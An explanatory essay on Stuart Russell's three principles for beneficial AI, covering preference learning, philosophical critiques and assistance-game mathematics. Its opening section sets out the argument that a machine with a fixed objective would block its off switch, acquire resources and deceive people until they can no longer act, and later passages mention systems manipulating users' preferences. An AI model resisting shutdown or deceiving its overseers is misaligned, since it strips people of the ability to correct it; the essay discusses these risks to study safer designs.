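# Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines and what they leave out

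## The three principles and the problem they are meant to solve

Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines are a proposal for designing artificial intelligence that people can keep under control however capable it becomes. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of a leading university textbook on AI, presented them for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Roughly, a machine should pursue whatever people want, should start out unsure what that is, and should learn it from what people do. Each principle departs from what Russell calls the standard model, the way engineers ordinarily build AI systems.

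### The standard model

In the standard model, engineers build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective, and let it run. A route planner gets a destination and a quantity to minimize. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) and learns whatever behavior collects the most reward over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2021) points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. AI researchers borrowed a definition of human intelligence as the ability to choose actions likely to achieve one's objectives. Russell accepts this definition for people, who are entitled to their own objectives, but a machine has only the objective that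 somebody wrote down for it.

Writing down the machine's objective is the hard part. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had watched Arthur Samuel's checkers program learn to play far better than Samuel did. He warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. King Midas got exactly what he asked for and lost his food and his daughter as a result. Russell thinks there is very little chance of stating everything that matters outside artificial settings such as chess. Omissions do more damage than one might expect, because an optimizer will often push what its objective leaves out to an extreme for a small gain in what the objective counts. In Russell's example, a robot minding hungry children in a house with an empty refrigerator cooks the cat, because its objective includes the cat's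 nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

None of this mattered much while machines were weak, since a person could switch one off, correct the objective and try again. Russell argues that this remedy fails as machines become more capable. Almost any fixed objective is easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on (as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead") and has more resources. So a machine that plans competently, even without malice or consciousness, has reason to block its off switch and acquire resources when its objective is wrong. It may even have reason to deceive people into thinking the objective is sensible until it is too late for them to act.

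The one present-day case Russell relies on is weaker than this argument about incentives. Social media platforms select content to maximize clicks. They can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that they become easier to predict. Russell believes that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. In the book, he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the 2021 essay, he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

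Rohin Shah, a researcher who summarized the book for AI safety specialists, accepts the move away from fixed objectives but doubts that it addresses the whole danger. Even with a better objective, a system may end up pursuing something other than what its designers trained it to pursue, a problem known as inner alignment.

### The principles

Russell's alternative is to build machines that pursue our objectives rather than their own, even though our objectives are in us and nobody can write them down. He states it as follows.

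1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Russell calls such a machine purely altruistic.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This makes it, in his word, humble.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The machine's task is then to learn to predict what each person would prefer.

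A purely altruistic machine has no interests of its own. It may protect itself to remain useful or to spare its owner the cost of repairs, but it places no value on its survival for its own sake. Russell explains this using the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires a robot to preserve its own existence. He calls that law unnecessary in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, because the only good reason for a robot to stay in working order is that people benefit, and the first principle already covers that. A separate preference for survival would add an incentive that could conflict with human well-being. Russell also means the word "human" literally. The machine serves people, and it takes animals into account because people care about them.

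Safety comes from the principle of humility, which requires the machine to be uncertain about its objective. A machine that is certain of its objective ignores a person jumping up and down and shouting "stop", because nothing the person does bears on what the objective is. If the machine is uncertain, it treats the shout as evidence. Someone who reaches for the off switch probably does so because they think the plan is bad for them, and the plan's only purpose was to serve that person, so the machine does better by stopping. A small mathematical model, the off-switch game, makes this argument exact. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell says that the uncertainty is less a principle than a statement of fact. Designers do not know what everyone wants, and a machine that acts as if they did is wrong.

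Human choices connect the machine to the objective. They give the phrase "human preferences" a meaning, and they let the machine improve with experience. Russell says it would probably be meaningless to claim that a preference exists if it made no difference to any choice a person makes or might make. Because he includes choices a person "might make", a wish still counts if someone never gets the chance to act on it but would if they could. Russell also interprets "behavior" very broadly. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he includes inaction, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. In his book, he finds evidence of preferences in Sumerian records of copper traded for barley and in people's habit of standing vases in the middle of a table, where they are less likely to fall.

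### Preferences, utilities and priors

The principles depend on a few terms from decision theory. Russell uses *preference* to mean a ranking of whole future lives. Suppose a person could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, and then say which was better, or that neither was. Their answer would reflect everything they care about, including what happens to other people and what happens long after their own death.

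An example from Russell's *Human Compatible* shows how the other terms work. He has an afternoon flight from Paris to Rome. He can leave home late that morning and run a small risk of missing it, or go the day before and spend the night in the departure lounge. *Utility* is a number that measures how strongly he prefers an outcome. Suppose catching the flight after a short wait has a utility of 100, catching it after a night in the lounge 40, and missing it 0. Suppose also that leaving in the morning gives him a 95 percent chance of catching the flight and that leaving the day before makes it certain. *Expected utility* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 for leaving in the morning and 40 for leaving the day before, so he should leave in the morning.

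Utility is different from money. Most people would take $10 million for certain over a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1,000,000,100, although the gamble pays a dollar more on average. When Russell asked his graduate students what odds would persuade them to gamble for the billion, they wanted about even odds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing some utility function, whether or not they calculate anything. One of the conditions is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

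Now suppose a machine has to book the taxi without knowing whether the traveler is going on holiday or to a sister's wedding. For a wedding guest, a missed flight might be worth −2,000. Leaving in the morning then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −5, and the night in the lounge is the better plan. The machine's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to each possibility before it sees the traveler do anything, say 90 percent for the holiday and 10 percent for the wedding. Averaged over both, the morning taxi has an expected utility of 85 and is still the better plan. Then the traveler looks up whether the terminal stays open overnight. If wedding guests do that 80 percent of the time and holidaymakers 1 percent, the probability of a wedding rises from 10 to about 90 percent. The expected utility of the morning taxi drops to about 5, and the machine should book for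 the day before or, better, ask the traveler.

The same example shows why uncertainty, the second principle, makes a difference only together with the third. If the machine could never learn more about the traveler, it could replace its two possibilities with their average, a missed flight worth −200, and pursue that as a fixed objective, just as in the standard model. Russell acknowledges this in the 2021 essay, and says the real difference between the two models is that in his, information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running.

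### What the principles do not claim

Russell intends the three principles as a guide for the people who design AI systems, not as rules for a machine to look up and obey. Readers have likened them to Asimov's laws, as Quanta Magazine did in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), because there are three of them and they concern robots.

Russell says the most common misreading of his proposal is that he wants to install a value system in machines, whether his own or someone else's. He writes of "preferences" because "value" suggests moral conviction in ordinary speech, while in economics and AI it is roughly a synonym for utility and applies to a pizza as much as to paradise. A machine could in principle keep a separate model of the preferences of each person on Earth, and he notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. A machine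 that learns from bad people need not become bad itself. If it observes an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, it should learn that he badly wants them educated, and look for a way to help that harms no one.

Russell also does not aim to build machines that resolve moral dilemmas. He argues that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, that a machine could get most of them wrong without catastrophe, and that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This reasoning works for the runaway trolleys he has in mind, but less well for the question of how much weight to give the possibly vast number of people not yet born, which he raises a few pages earlier and calls perhaps the most important complication of the first principle. That question has good arguments on several sides, and the stakes are enormous.

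Anyone who writes a list of values for a machine can forget an item, and the optimizer will then sacrifice it. Russell's principles instead give the machine one goal, to satisfy human preferences, and leave it to discover what those preferences are. Russell can therefore reply to the common objection that some good is missing by saying that if people care about it, their preferences already include it. When people ask whether such machines would do away with human autonomy, for example, he answers that people do not want to become feeble and dependent, so a well-designed machine will sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces.

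The reply is strong, but it shifts the risk of omission to how preferences are defined, whose preferences count, and how they are interpreted and combined. Russell himself makes choices at these points. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, reports objecting to Russell that humanity has no single set of values. Russell replied that a machine maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities would automatically respect that plurality. He then added that a person's right to life trumps another's religious belief that requires killing that person, "every time". A sum of utilities does not guarantee that result, because it depends on how many people hold the belief and how strongly, so the guarantee has to come from something other than the sum.

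### How the proposal developed

The third principle is the oldest of the three. Early in 1997 Russell was discussing with two colleagues who studied animal movement how they might train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning. They were stuck because nobody knew what reward a fly or a cockroach was maximizing. On a walk to the supermarket he noticed how the slope and the broken paving altered his gait, and realized that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behavior and needed to find the reward. He called the task inverse reinforcement learning and published on it in 1998 and, with Andrew Ng, in 2000. He did not know then that economists had been working on a similar problem since the late 1970s.

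In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell modeled the person and the machine together in what is now called an assistance game. Both receive the human's payoff, but only the human knows at the start what it is. Shah matches the shared payoff to the principle of altruism, the machine's initial ignorance of that payoff to humility, and the human's moves to the evidence about human preferences.

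The wording of the principles took longer to settle. In early slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell wrote of "human values" and called behavior the "best source" of information about them. He gave a TED talk on the principles, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, in April 2017. By the time of the book, he had replaced "values" with "preferences" and "best" with "ultimate". "Ultimate" makes the stronger claim, because calling behavior the "best" source implies that there are others.

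Russell has never presented the result as finished, and he describes "provably beneficial", his phrase for the machines he hopes for, as an aspiration. In both later essays he names social aggregation as an open problem, meaning how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. This includes how to treat the preferences of evil individuals, how to treat goods that people want mainly in order to have more than others, and how to compare one person's preferences with another's. He gives equal prominence to the plasticity of preferences, meaning that they change with experience and that a machine might change them on purpose. In the 2022 essay he adds the problem of human error, with the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess, assumes perfect rationality, and concludes that the player wanted to lose. He also discusses enforcement there and is more pessimistic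 about it, since nothing in the principles stops somebody from building a machine without them.

A person's ranking of possible future lives may be unsettled or based on a mistake, and it may leave out some things of value. If people can make mistakes, many different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior. A machine has a reason to defer to a person only while it has something to learn from them, and a bad enough prior can remove that reason from the start. When more than one person is involved, the machine has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss without an agreed scale for comparing them. A machine that counts every preference will also count some people's desire for others to suffer. Preferences change over a lifetime, so a machine must serve either the present self or a later one, and it can make preferences easier to satisfy by changing them itself. People not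 yet born make no choices for a machine to observe, and on Russell's terms, what animals want counts only as far as some human cares about it.

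## What counts as a preference, and which values it may miss

### Two films of a life

Russell defines a preference as the choice a person would make between two filmed lives. He uses films of whole lives because they show how things turn out, which descriptions of real choices don't. Suppose a careers counselor asks Alice, who is about to leave school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. She may not know how she feels about coal dust and book dust, she cannot work out what she would make of either career, and she has no idea how long the local mine will last. Her answer is largely a guess about these things, so Russell treats it only as evidence of her preferences.

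Nobody can carry out this test, but Russell thinks a clear answer would often emerge long before the films had filled in every detail. He also thinks the answer exists before anyone knows it. He gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others liken to sewage. He had deliberately never tried it when he wrote the book, but there was already a fact about whether he would like it. A machine could therefore know someone's preference better than that person does, for instance by detecting a strong genetic predisposition to hate durian. People can also be wrong about what they prefer, like someone who avoids the fruit for years and then loves it when a friend slips some into a salad.

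Because the films show everything, including how a result comes about, Russell can answer a common complaint that machines pursuing outcomes ignore how they reach them. Harriet, whose imaginary robot Robbie appears throughout the book, wants to climb Everest. A crude machine would pick her up and set her down on the summit. Russell says she would object, because she wanted the challenge and the exultation of managing it herself. Being carried up would be a different life from climbing, and she prefers the one in which she climbs. A well-designed Robbie might check her training and equipment and stay available in case of an accident. He might also have to accept her right to run an appreciable risk of death. The same answer gives some weight to moral rules, since people who believe strongly in a rule are unhappy when someone breaks it.

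However, a "right" to decide involves more than getting the life one would choose after seeing both films. Suppose Robbie is confident that Harriet, after seeing them, would choose the life in which she stayed at home. Her decision to go is then only evidence of what she wants, and poor evidence. Someone who believes in her right to decide would let her go anyway. On Russell's account, Robbie has a reason to let her go only if she cares about making the decision herself. Most people do care about that, so the reply usually works, but it makes respect for Harriet's choice depend on whether she cares about making it.

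### Leaving the content to each person

Earlier utilitarians tried to say what was worth wanting. Jeremy Bentham chose happiness, John Stuart Mill put intellectual pleasures far above sensations, and G. E. Moore favored states of mind such as the contemplation of beauty. Any such choice gives an optimizer something to exploit. Russell quotes Stuart Armstrong's warning that machines told to maximize pleasure might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". He sees no need for philosophers, and even less for AI researchers, to specify the content of human preferences. Instead he adopts the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* likewise aims for technologies that respond to human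 values and needs "whatever they are".

Russell uses the same principle to answer the charge of putting values into machines. He told Gardels that if an action affected only Chinese people, the machine would follow the communitarian values they supposedly hold, and if it affected only Americans, it would follow their supposed individualism. A choice that affected both groups would require tradeoffs, even if the United Nations or God were making it.

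That is a fair answer about the content of people's values. But designers still build one value into the machine, that preferences are what it should serve, and the cases that follow raise doubts about it.

### Mistakes, and wishes that reach beyond one's own life

Harsanyi did not think that people are always better off when they get what they choose. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes in medication B and asks for it, though it would do almost nothing for him. His informed preference is for A.

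Russell's films lead to the same conclusion, since Ron would watch himself fail to recover on B. The definition can therefore handle misinformation of this kind, but the machine still has to work out that Ron wants A when it sees him ask for B. As Harsanyi says, informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

Addiction is harder, because a drug user may know all the facts and still be torn. Harsanyi goes by the person's own considered judgment. If the user decides on reflection to quit, and perhaps seeks medical help, Harsanyi counts that as the real preference, even if the user gives in whenever the urge comes. If the user decides on reflection to keep taking the drug, Harsanyi accepts that too. He also disqualifies some preferences as spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands dozens of times a day, or a taste someone adopted because it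 is fashionable and now half believes in. The films help less with self-deception, because a man who has talked himself into loving opera will still be deceiving himself while he watches them.

Harsanyi favors defining utility by preferences rather than happiness because people want their children to be happy, and want actual love and respect, even if an illusion of these would feel the same. This is awkward for Russell's test, because he describes each film as a "virtual experience" of a life. Two marriages could feel identical to the husband even though in one of them his wife deceives him for forty years. If the films showed only what he experiences, they would be the same film. They would also stop at his death, yet Russell says that preferences extend arbitrarily far into the future. Russell's 2022 essay avoids the problem by referring to preferences among "lotteries over complete futures",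 where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Complete futures include events the person never experiences, so the films have to include them too.

Satisfying a person's preference need not do that person any good. Suppose a man signs a petition to save a remote lake, forgets about it and dies, and the lake recovers fifty years later. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to see how his life went better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) separate "welfare preferences", which concern a person's own welfare, from preferences about what is best all things considered. They think that discussions of adding up preferences often confuse the two. Russell can accept the distinction, because his first principle is about realizing preferences and doesn't require each one to benefit the person who holds it. A machine that ignored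 people's wishes about anything beyond their own lives would serve an altruist badly. The distinction becomes pressing when a machine has to weigh one person's wishes about the world against another person's welfare.

### The remembered life and the lived one

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment that seems to show people preferring more discomfort to less. As Russell describes it, each subject did two trials, seven minutes apart and in either order. In one, the subject held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the other, the subject did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C, which is still unpleasantly cold. Kahneman then asked the subjects which trial they would rather repeat, and the great majority chose the longer one.

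If discomfort adds up from moment to moment, this choice makes no sense, because the longer trial contains all of the shorter one plus more discomfort. Kahneman explains it by distinguishing the experiencing self, which lives through the trial, from the remembering self, which makes the decisions. The remembering self judges a trial mainly by its worst and last moments and largely neglects how long it lasted. The two trials are equally bad at their worst, but the longer one ends one degree warmer, so the remembering self prefers it. Kahneman wrote that the remembering self "simply made a mistake", but also that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want.

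Russell replies that nothing requires people to value an experience by adding up its moments. Suppose Harriet can have five moments worth 10 each, for a total of 50, or five worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, for a total of 40. She may prefer the second. Memories also have value of their own. A wedding day, or an afternoon spent picking blackberries and making jam, can help someone through years of drudgery, and the remembering self is the best judge of what will be remembered.

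This defense works better for weddings than for cold water, because the memory of slightly warmer water is unlikely to comfort many people years later. Researchers could learn why subjects chose the longer trial by telling them that it is the shorter one with 30 unpleasant seconds added. Subjects who then switched to the shorter trial would have been mistaken about the past, and their informed preferences, in Harsanyi's sense, would match those of the experiencing self. Russell's answer would hold for subjects who still chose the longer trial, because they would be showing a real preference about how things end.

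The result also casts some doubt on the films. Russell imagines a person who experiences each life "in a compressed form" and then compares them, which means comparing memories. If people neglect duration in an experience that lasts a minute and a half, they may well neglect it over eighty years, and choose decades of dull misery with a happy ending over a better life that ended badly. It is not obvious that the viewer's judgment should override that of the person who must live through those decades.

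### Preferences shaped by deprivation and by evolution

People also adapt their wishes to what they can get, a point that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. *Autonomy Agency and Responsibility* gives the example of an employee whose boss keeps asking for extra, unpaid hours. The employee fears losing the job and thinks there are few others, but also wants the business to do well. The employee may come to embrace the unpaid work because doing so makes the burden easier to bear.

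The films would undo part of this, because a film of life in a better job will correct any mistakes the employee has made about other jobs. But Russell says that the answer depends on "who you are now", and the employee may watch both films and still want the unpaid hours, in which case more information doesn't help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that when preferences adapt to an oppressive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so a machine can't decide which to serve by comparing their quality. People who have learned to want little can be satisfied with little, so a machine that shared out resources according to preferences could end up giving them the least.

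In Russell's defense, the alternative is for someone else to tell the employee what to want, and that person may be mistaken or have interests of their own. Preference autonomy protects people from this, but it has a drawback that mostly affects people who have learned from their circumstances to expect little.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) look for distortion in the evolutionary origins of human values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to this pill, because it shaped many human values by favoring whatever helped people reproduce, whether or not it was right. Some philosophers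 use the argument only against particular values, such as egoism or the desire for retribution, while others use it against morality as a whole.

Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, but their case does not depend on the arguments being sound. If an engineer has reason to suspect that human values are badly mistaken, it makes no sense for her to ignore that suspicion and align a powerful machine with them. Researchers favor human preferences as a target partly because they can measure them, and Dale and Saad reply that being measurable does not make something the right target.

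Much of this debunking argument does not apply to Russell's proposal, because it attacks the justification for beliefs, and wanting to be warm or to see one's children is not a belief. An evolutionary explanation of why people hate pain does not make pain any less bad for them. Russell's machine pursues what people want, whether or not they are right to want it. If the argument leads people to stop wanting retribution, the machine will follow their new preferences.

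But the decision to build a machine that serves only human preferences is itself a moral judgment, and a bias toward one's own species is among the values that philosophers have tried to debunk in this way. Dale and Saad allow that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if it can't significantly affect anyone else. They worry about systems that could shape the whole future of humanity, which are the machines Russell has in mind.

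### The wish for ease

Russell himself raises one of the most troubling cases. By his estimate, the more than a hundred billion people who have lived have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, because civilization could continue only in the minds of the next generation. Once machines can run everything, the practical reason to go on learning disappears, and Russell thinks the loss would be very hard to reverse. He illustrates this future with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine meets every human need, people gradually forget how it works, and nobody can repair it when it begins to fail.

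Well-designed machines would sometimes refuse to help, as with the shoelaces, but Russell points out that people can overrule them. In the 2022 essay, he imagines people who find exertion tiring and so build systems that are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". He calls this a very slippery slope.

He also describes a tragedy of the commons. For any one person, years of hard study may seem pointless when machines already have the skill, but if everyone reasons like this, humanity loses its autonomy. The problem doesn't show up when each person watches the two films alone, because someone might reasonably prefer the easier of two lives as long as other people maintain the skills. If everyone chooses the easier life, they may all end up in a world they would all rank below a more strenuous one.

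Russell thinks the solution has to be cultural. He wants a movement to "reshape our ideals and preferences towards autonomy, agency, and ability", calls this preference engineering on a global scale, and suggests that superintelligent machines might need to help. This is in tension with his view that nobody should decide what other people's preferences ought to be. The two can be reconciled for people who, on reflection, already want to stay capable but need help doing so, much like Harsanyi's drug user who has decided to quit. If someone still prefers comfort after thinking it over, the three principles give no grounds for overruling them.

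### Values that resist ranking

Some philosophers deny that people have a complete ranking of possible lives, even one that is hard to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better.

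Russell's test allows a viewer to "express indifference", but being torn is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between the two lives would stay if offered an extra $1,000 to do so, but most people who are really torn still couldn't choose. If u is the person's utility and neither life is better, then u(stay) = u(leave). Since more money is better, u(stay with $1,000) > u(stay) = u(leave). If the person still cannot choose, no utility function can represent their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite empirical work as evidence that people have such gaps. Gaps violate completeness, another condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because completeness requires that any two options be either ranked or tied.

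The usual defense of completeness is that anyone with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. The person who is staying with $1,000 might swap that for leaving, since neither seems better, and then swap leaving for staying without the money, losing $1,000 through two trades that each looked harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule that decision theorists recently worked out, which is never to accept an option worse than one you have already turned down. The rule blocks the second trade, so the person can keep the gap without losing money.

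Spizzirri (2026) makes this point against Russell in *The Specification Trap*. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, the human utility function that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Russell's machine is uncertain which utility function Harriet has, but its design assumes that she has one, so no observation could lead it to conclude that she has none. Spizzirri argues that giving the machine several separate objectives only postpones the problem, because to act it must still weigh them, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale. Spizzirri objects more broadly to value specifications that stop changing, and in that respect considers Russell's approach a real improvement over a fixed target.

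The criticism of the model is correct, but it is less clear how much harm the flaw would do. Russell concedes that preference is "an idealization that fails to match reality in several ways". He compares assuming a rational human to an engineer's assuming a perfectly rigid beam, and adds that the assumption about humans is probably much worse. Engineers still assume rigidity where the bending is slight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade values off against each other when they buy groceries or plan a trip. Choices like the emigrant's are rare enough that a machine could ask about them.

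But the machine must first recognize gaps in a person's preferences. A machine that can represent only rankings and ties will treat a gap as a near tie, infer that little is at stake, and perhaps make the choice itself. It may also treat the person's eventual choice as proof of a preference and steer them the same way next time. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the machine a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number, one of the representations that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

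### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include a researcher at Russell's own university, think that gaps are only part of what is wrong. They use the word "preferentist" for approaches to AI alignment built on four theses:

1. People act, at least roughly, so as to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyze AI systems by that standard.
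3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the claim about how people act. They argue that human errors are too systematic to treat as random noise, and that preferences come from deeper values. A preference only ranks one option above another. If two people prefer the same movie, one because it is beautiful and the other because it is short, that shared ranking is a poor guide to what either will enjoy next. In the model Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs those values against each other as far as possible, and then acts. Russell could accept most of this. The preferences he has in mind rank whole lives, including the next movie, and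 he agrees that machines will need to understand how people think to learn that ranking.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have other objections to expected utility as a standard of rationality besides the argument about gaps. They argue that many utility functions are too complex for any agent to maximize consistently, and that almost any behavior, even doing nothing, counts as maximizing something. The theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would like AI systems to be coherent within a task without ranking one series of tasks above another. An assistant that adds up its success over all its tasks has a reason to talk its user into easy requests, and dropping the ranking removes that reason. They admit that it is unclear how to build this on a large scale, and that uncertainty about the utility function, Russell's own solution, may also prevent dangerous incentives.

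Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines aim for "the normative ideal of a good assistant" instead of satisfying one person's preferences. Preferences change, adapt to circumstances and depend on other people, so they are not enough to determine what a machine should aim for. A good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what the user wants. It leaves hard choices to the user, respects the values behind a request, and may refuse to harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI developers were already working this way in 2024 under a misleading name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate higher. The raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for themselves, though developers describe this as learning human preferences.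 In Constitutional AI, a related method, developers write the standards down, and the model criticizes and revises its own answers to fit them.

Their objections to combining everyone's preferences are partly practical. Planning for all of humanity at once is computationally intractable, and no developer who could realistically build an impartial planner has an incentive to. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

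Russell has a good answer, which is that norms can serve preferences. He cites Mill's remark that sailors go to sea with the almanac already calculated, and says that a machine with limited computing power may do more good by following rules than by working everything out each time. One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own examples supports him. Most users might enjoy an AI system that writes copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. They say one could justify the veto by respect for persons, or as a policy that everyone would prefer once they understood the costs and benefits. The second justification treats the norm as an informed preference.

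The two views differ when everyone affected by a norm would, on full information, prefer to break it. Russell's principles then favor breaking it, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also ask how people came to have their preferences and whether those preferences are acceptable. A written norm can leave out something important, just as a written objective can, whereas a person's ranking of whole lives includes everything that person cares about. But people can read a written norm, argue about it and check whether a machine has followed it. Nobody can inspect a ranking of whole lives, and a machine has to infer it from what people do.

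## Inferring preferences from behavior

The usual starting point for learning what somebody wants is inverse reinforcement learning. The machine watches a person, assumes they are acting well or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would make their behavior a sensible choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using this method to build an assistant. One is that a machine that watches Harriet every morning will learn that coffee is rewarding, and if it adopts her reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the permanent aim of getting Harriet what she wants.

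The other flaw is that the method assumes Harriet acts as if she were alone. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone how to make it. If she knew the machine was learning, she would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare coffee, and the machine would ask what the button with the steam symbol is for. Inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this teaching or these questions.

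### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both parties into one game, which has the following parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the machine
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the two take those actions
- Θ, the preferences the human might have, one of which, θ, is the true one
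- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a single reward that counts for both players and depends on θ
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which give the machine its prior
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

Only the human learns θ at the start. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The shared reward measures how well the machine is doing, but the machine has to choose its actions based on the history of states and actions, without seeing θ. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward.

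Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies for the human and the machine that depends only on the current state and the probabilities the machine currently gives to each θ. The machine therefore doesn't need to store the history behind those probabilities. Finding an optimal pair is still very slow in all but small games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. This let them solve larger games, in which the human taught the machine and the machine interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

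### Actions as messages

An example from the 2016 paper shows the benefit of teaching a machine one's preferences. Harriet needs office supplies and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The machine starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1. Harriet makes two items while the machine observes, and then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a machine that assumes she is acting alone learns from the two staples only that θ is below one half, so it takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 by giving up 0.02. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the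 machine interprets her choice accordingly.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes what can go wrong when a machine treats actions only as steps in a task. In its example, a person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and the person will add one more before the robot adds the last. The person wants both new blocks at the side. The robot assigns this shape a probability of only 25 percent, and assigns 75 percent to a shape with one new block at the side and one on top.

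The person, who wants the first shape, puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the first shape would always do that, while someone who wanted the other would do it half the time, since the order of the blocks doesn't matter for that shape. The robot's probability for the first shape therefore rises from 25 percent to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40 percent. Because this is still below half, the robot puts its own block on top and spoils the shape. If the person had started on top, the result would have been the same wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below one third, no move by the person can produce that shape, however rational the robot takes the person to be.

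A robot that expects people to signal can reason further. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by starting on top, with no extra effort, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one move is enough to identify the goal when every goal has its own signal that takes no extra effort and the person is perfectly rational. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more to what people do, which leaves them more control over the result.

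People and machines might also arrive at a code through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times, with a possibly different private preference in each round. It gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

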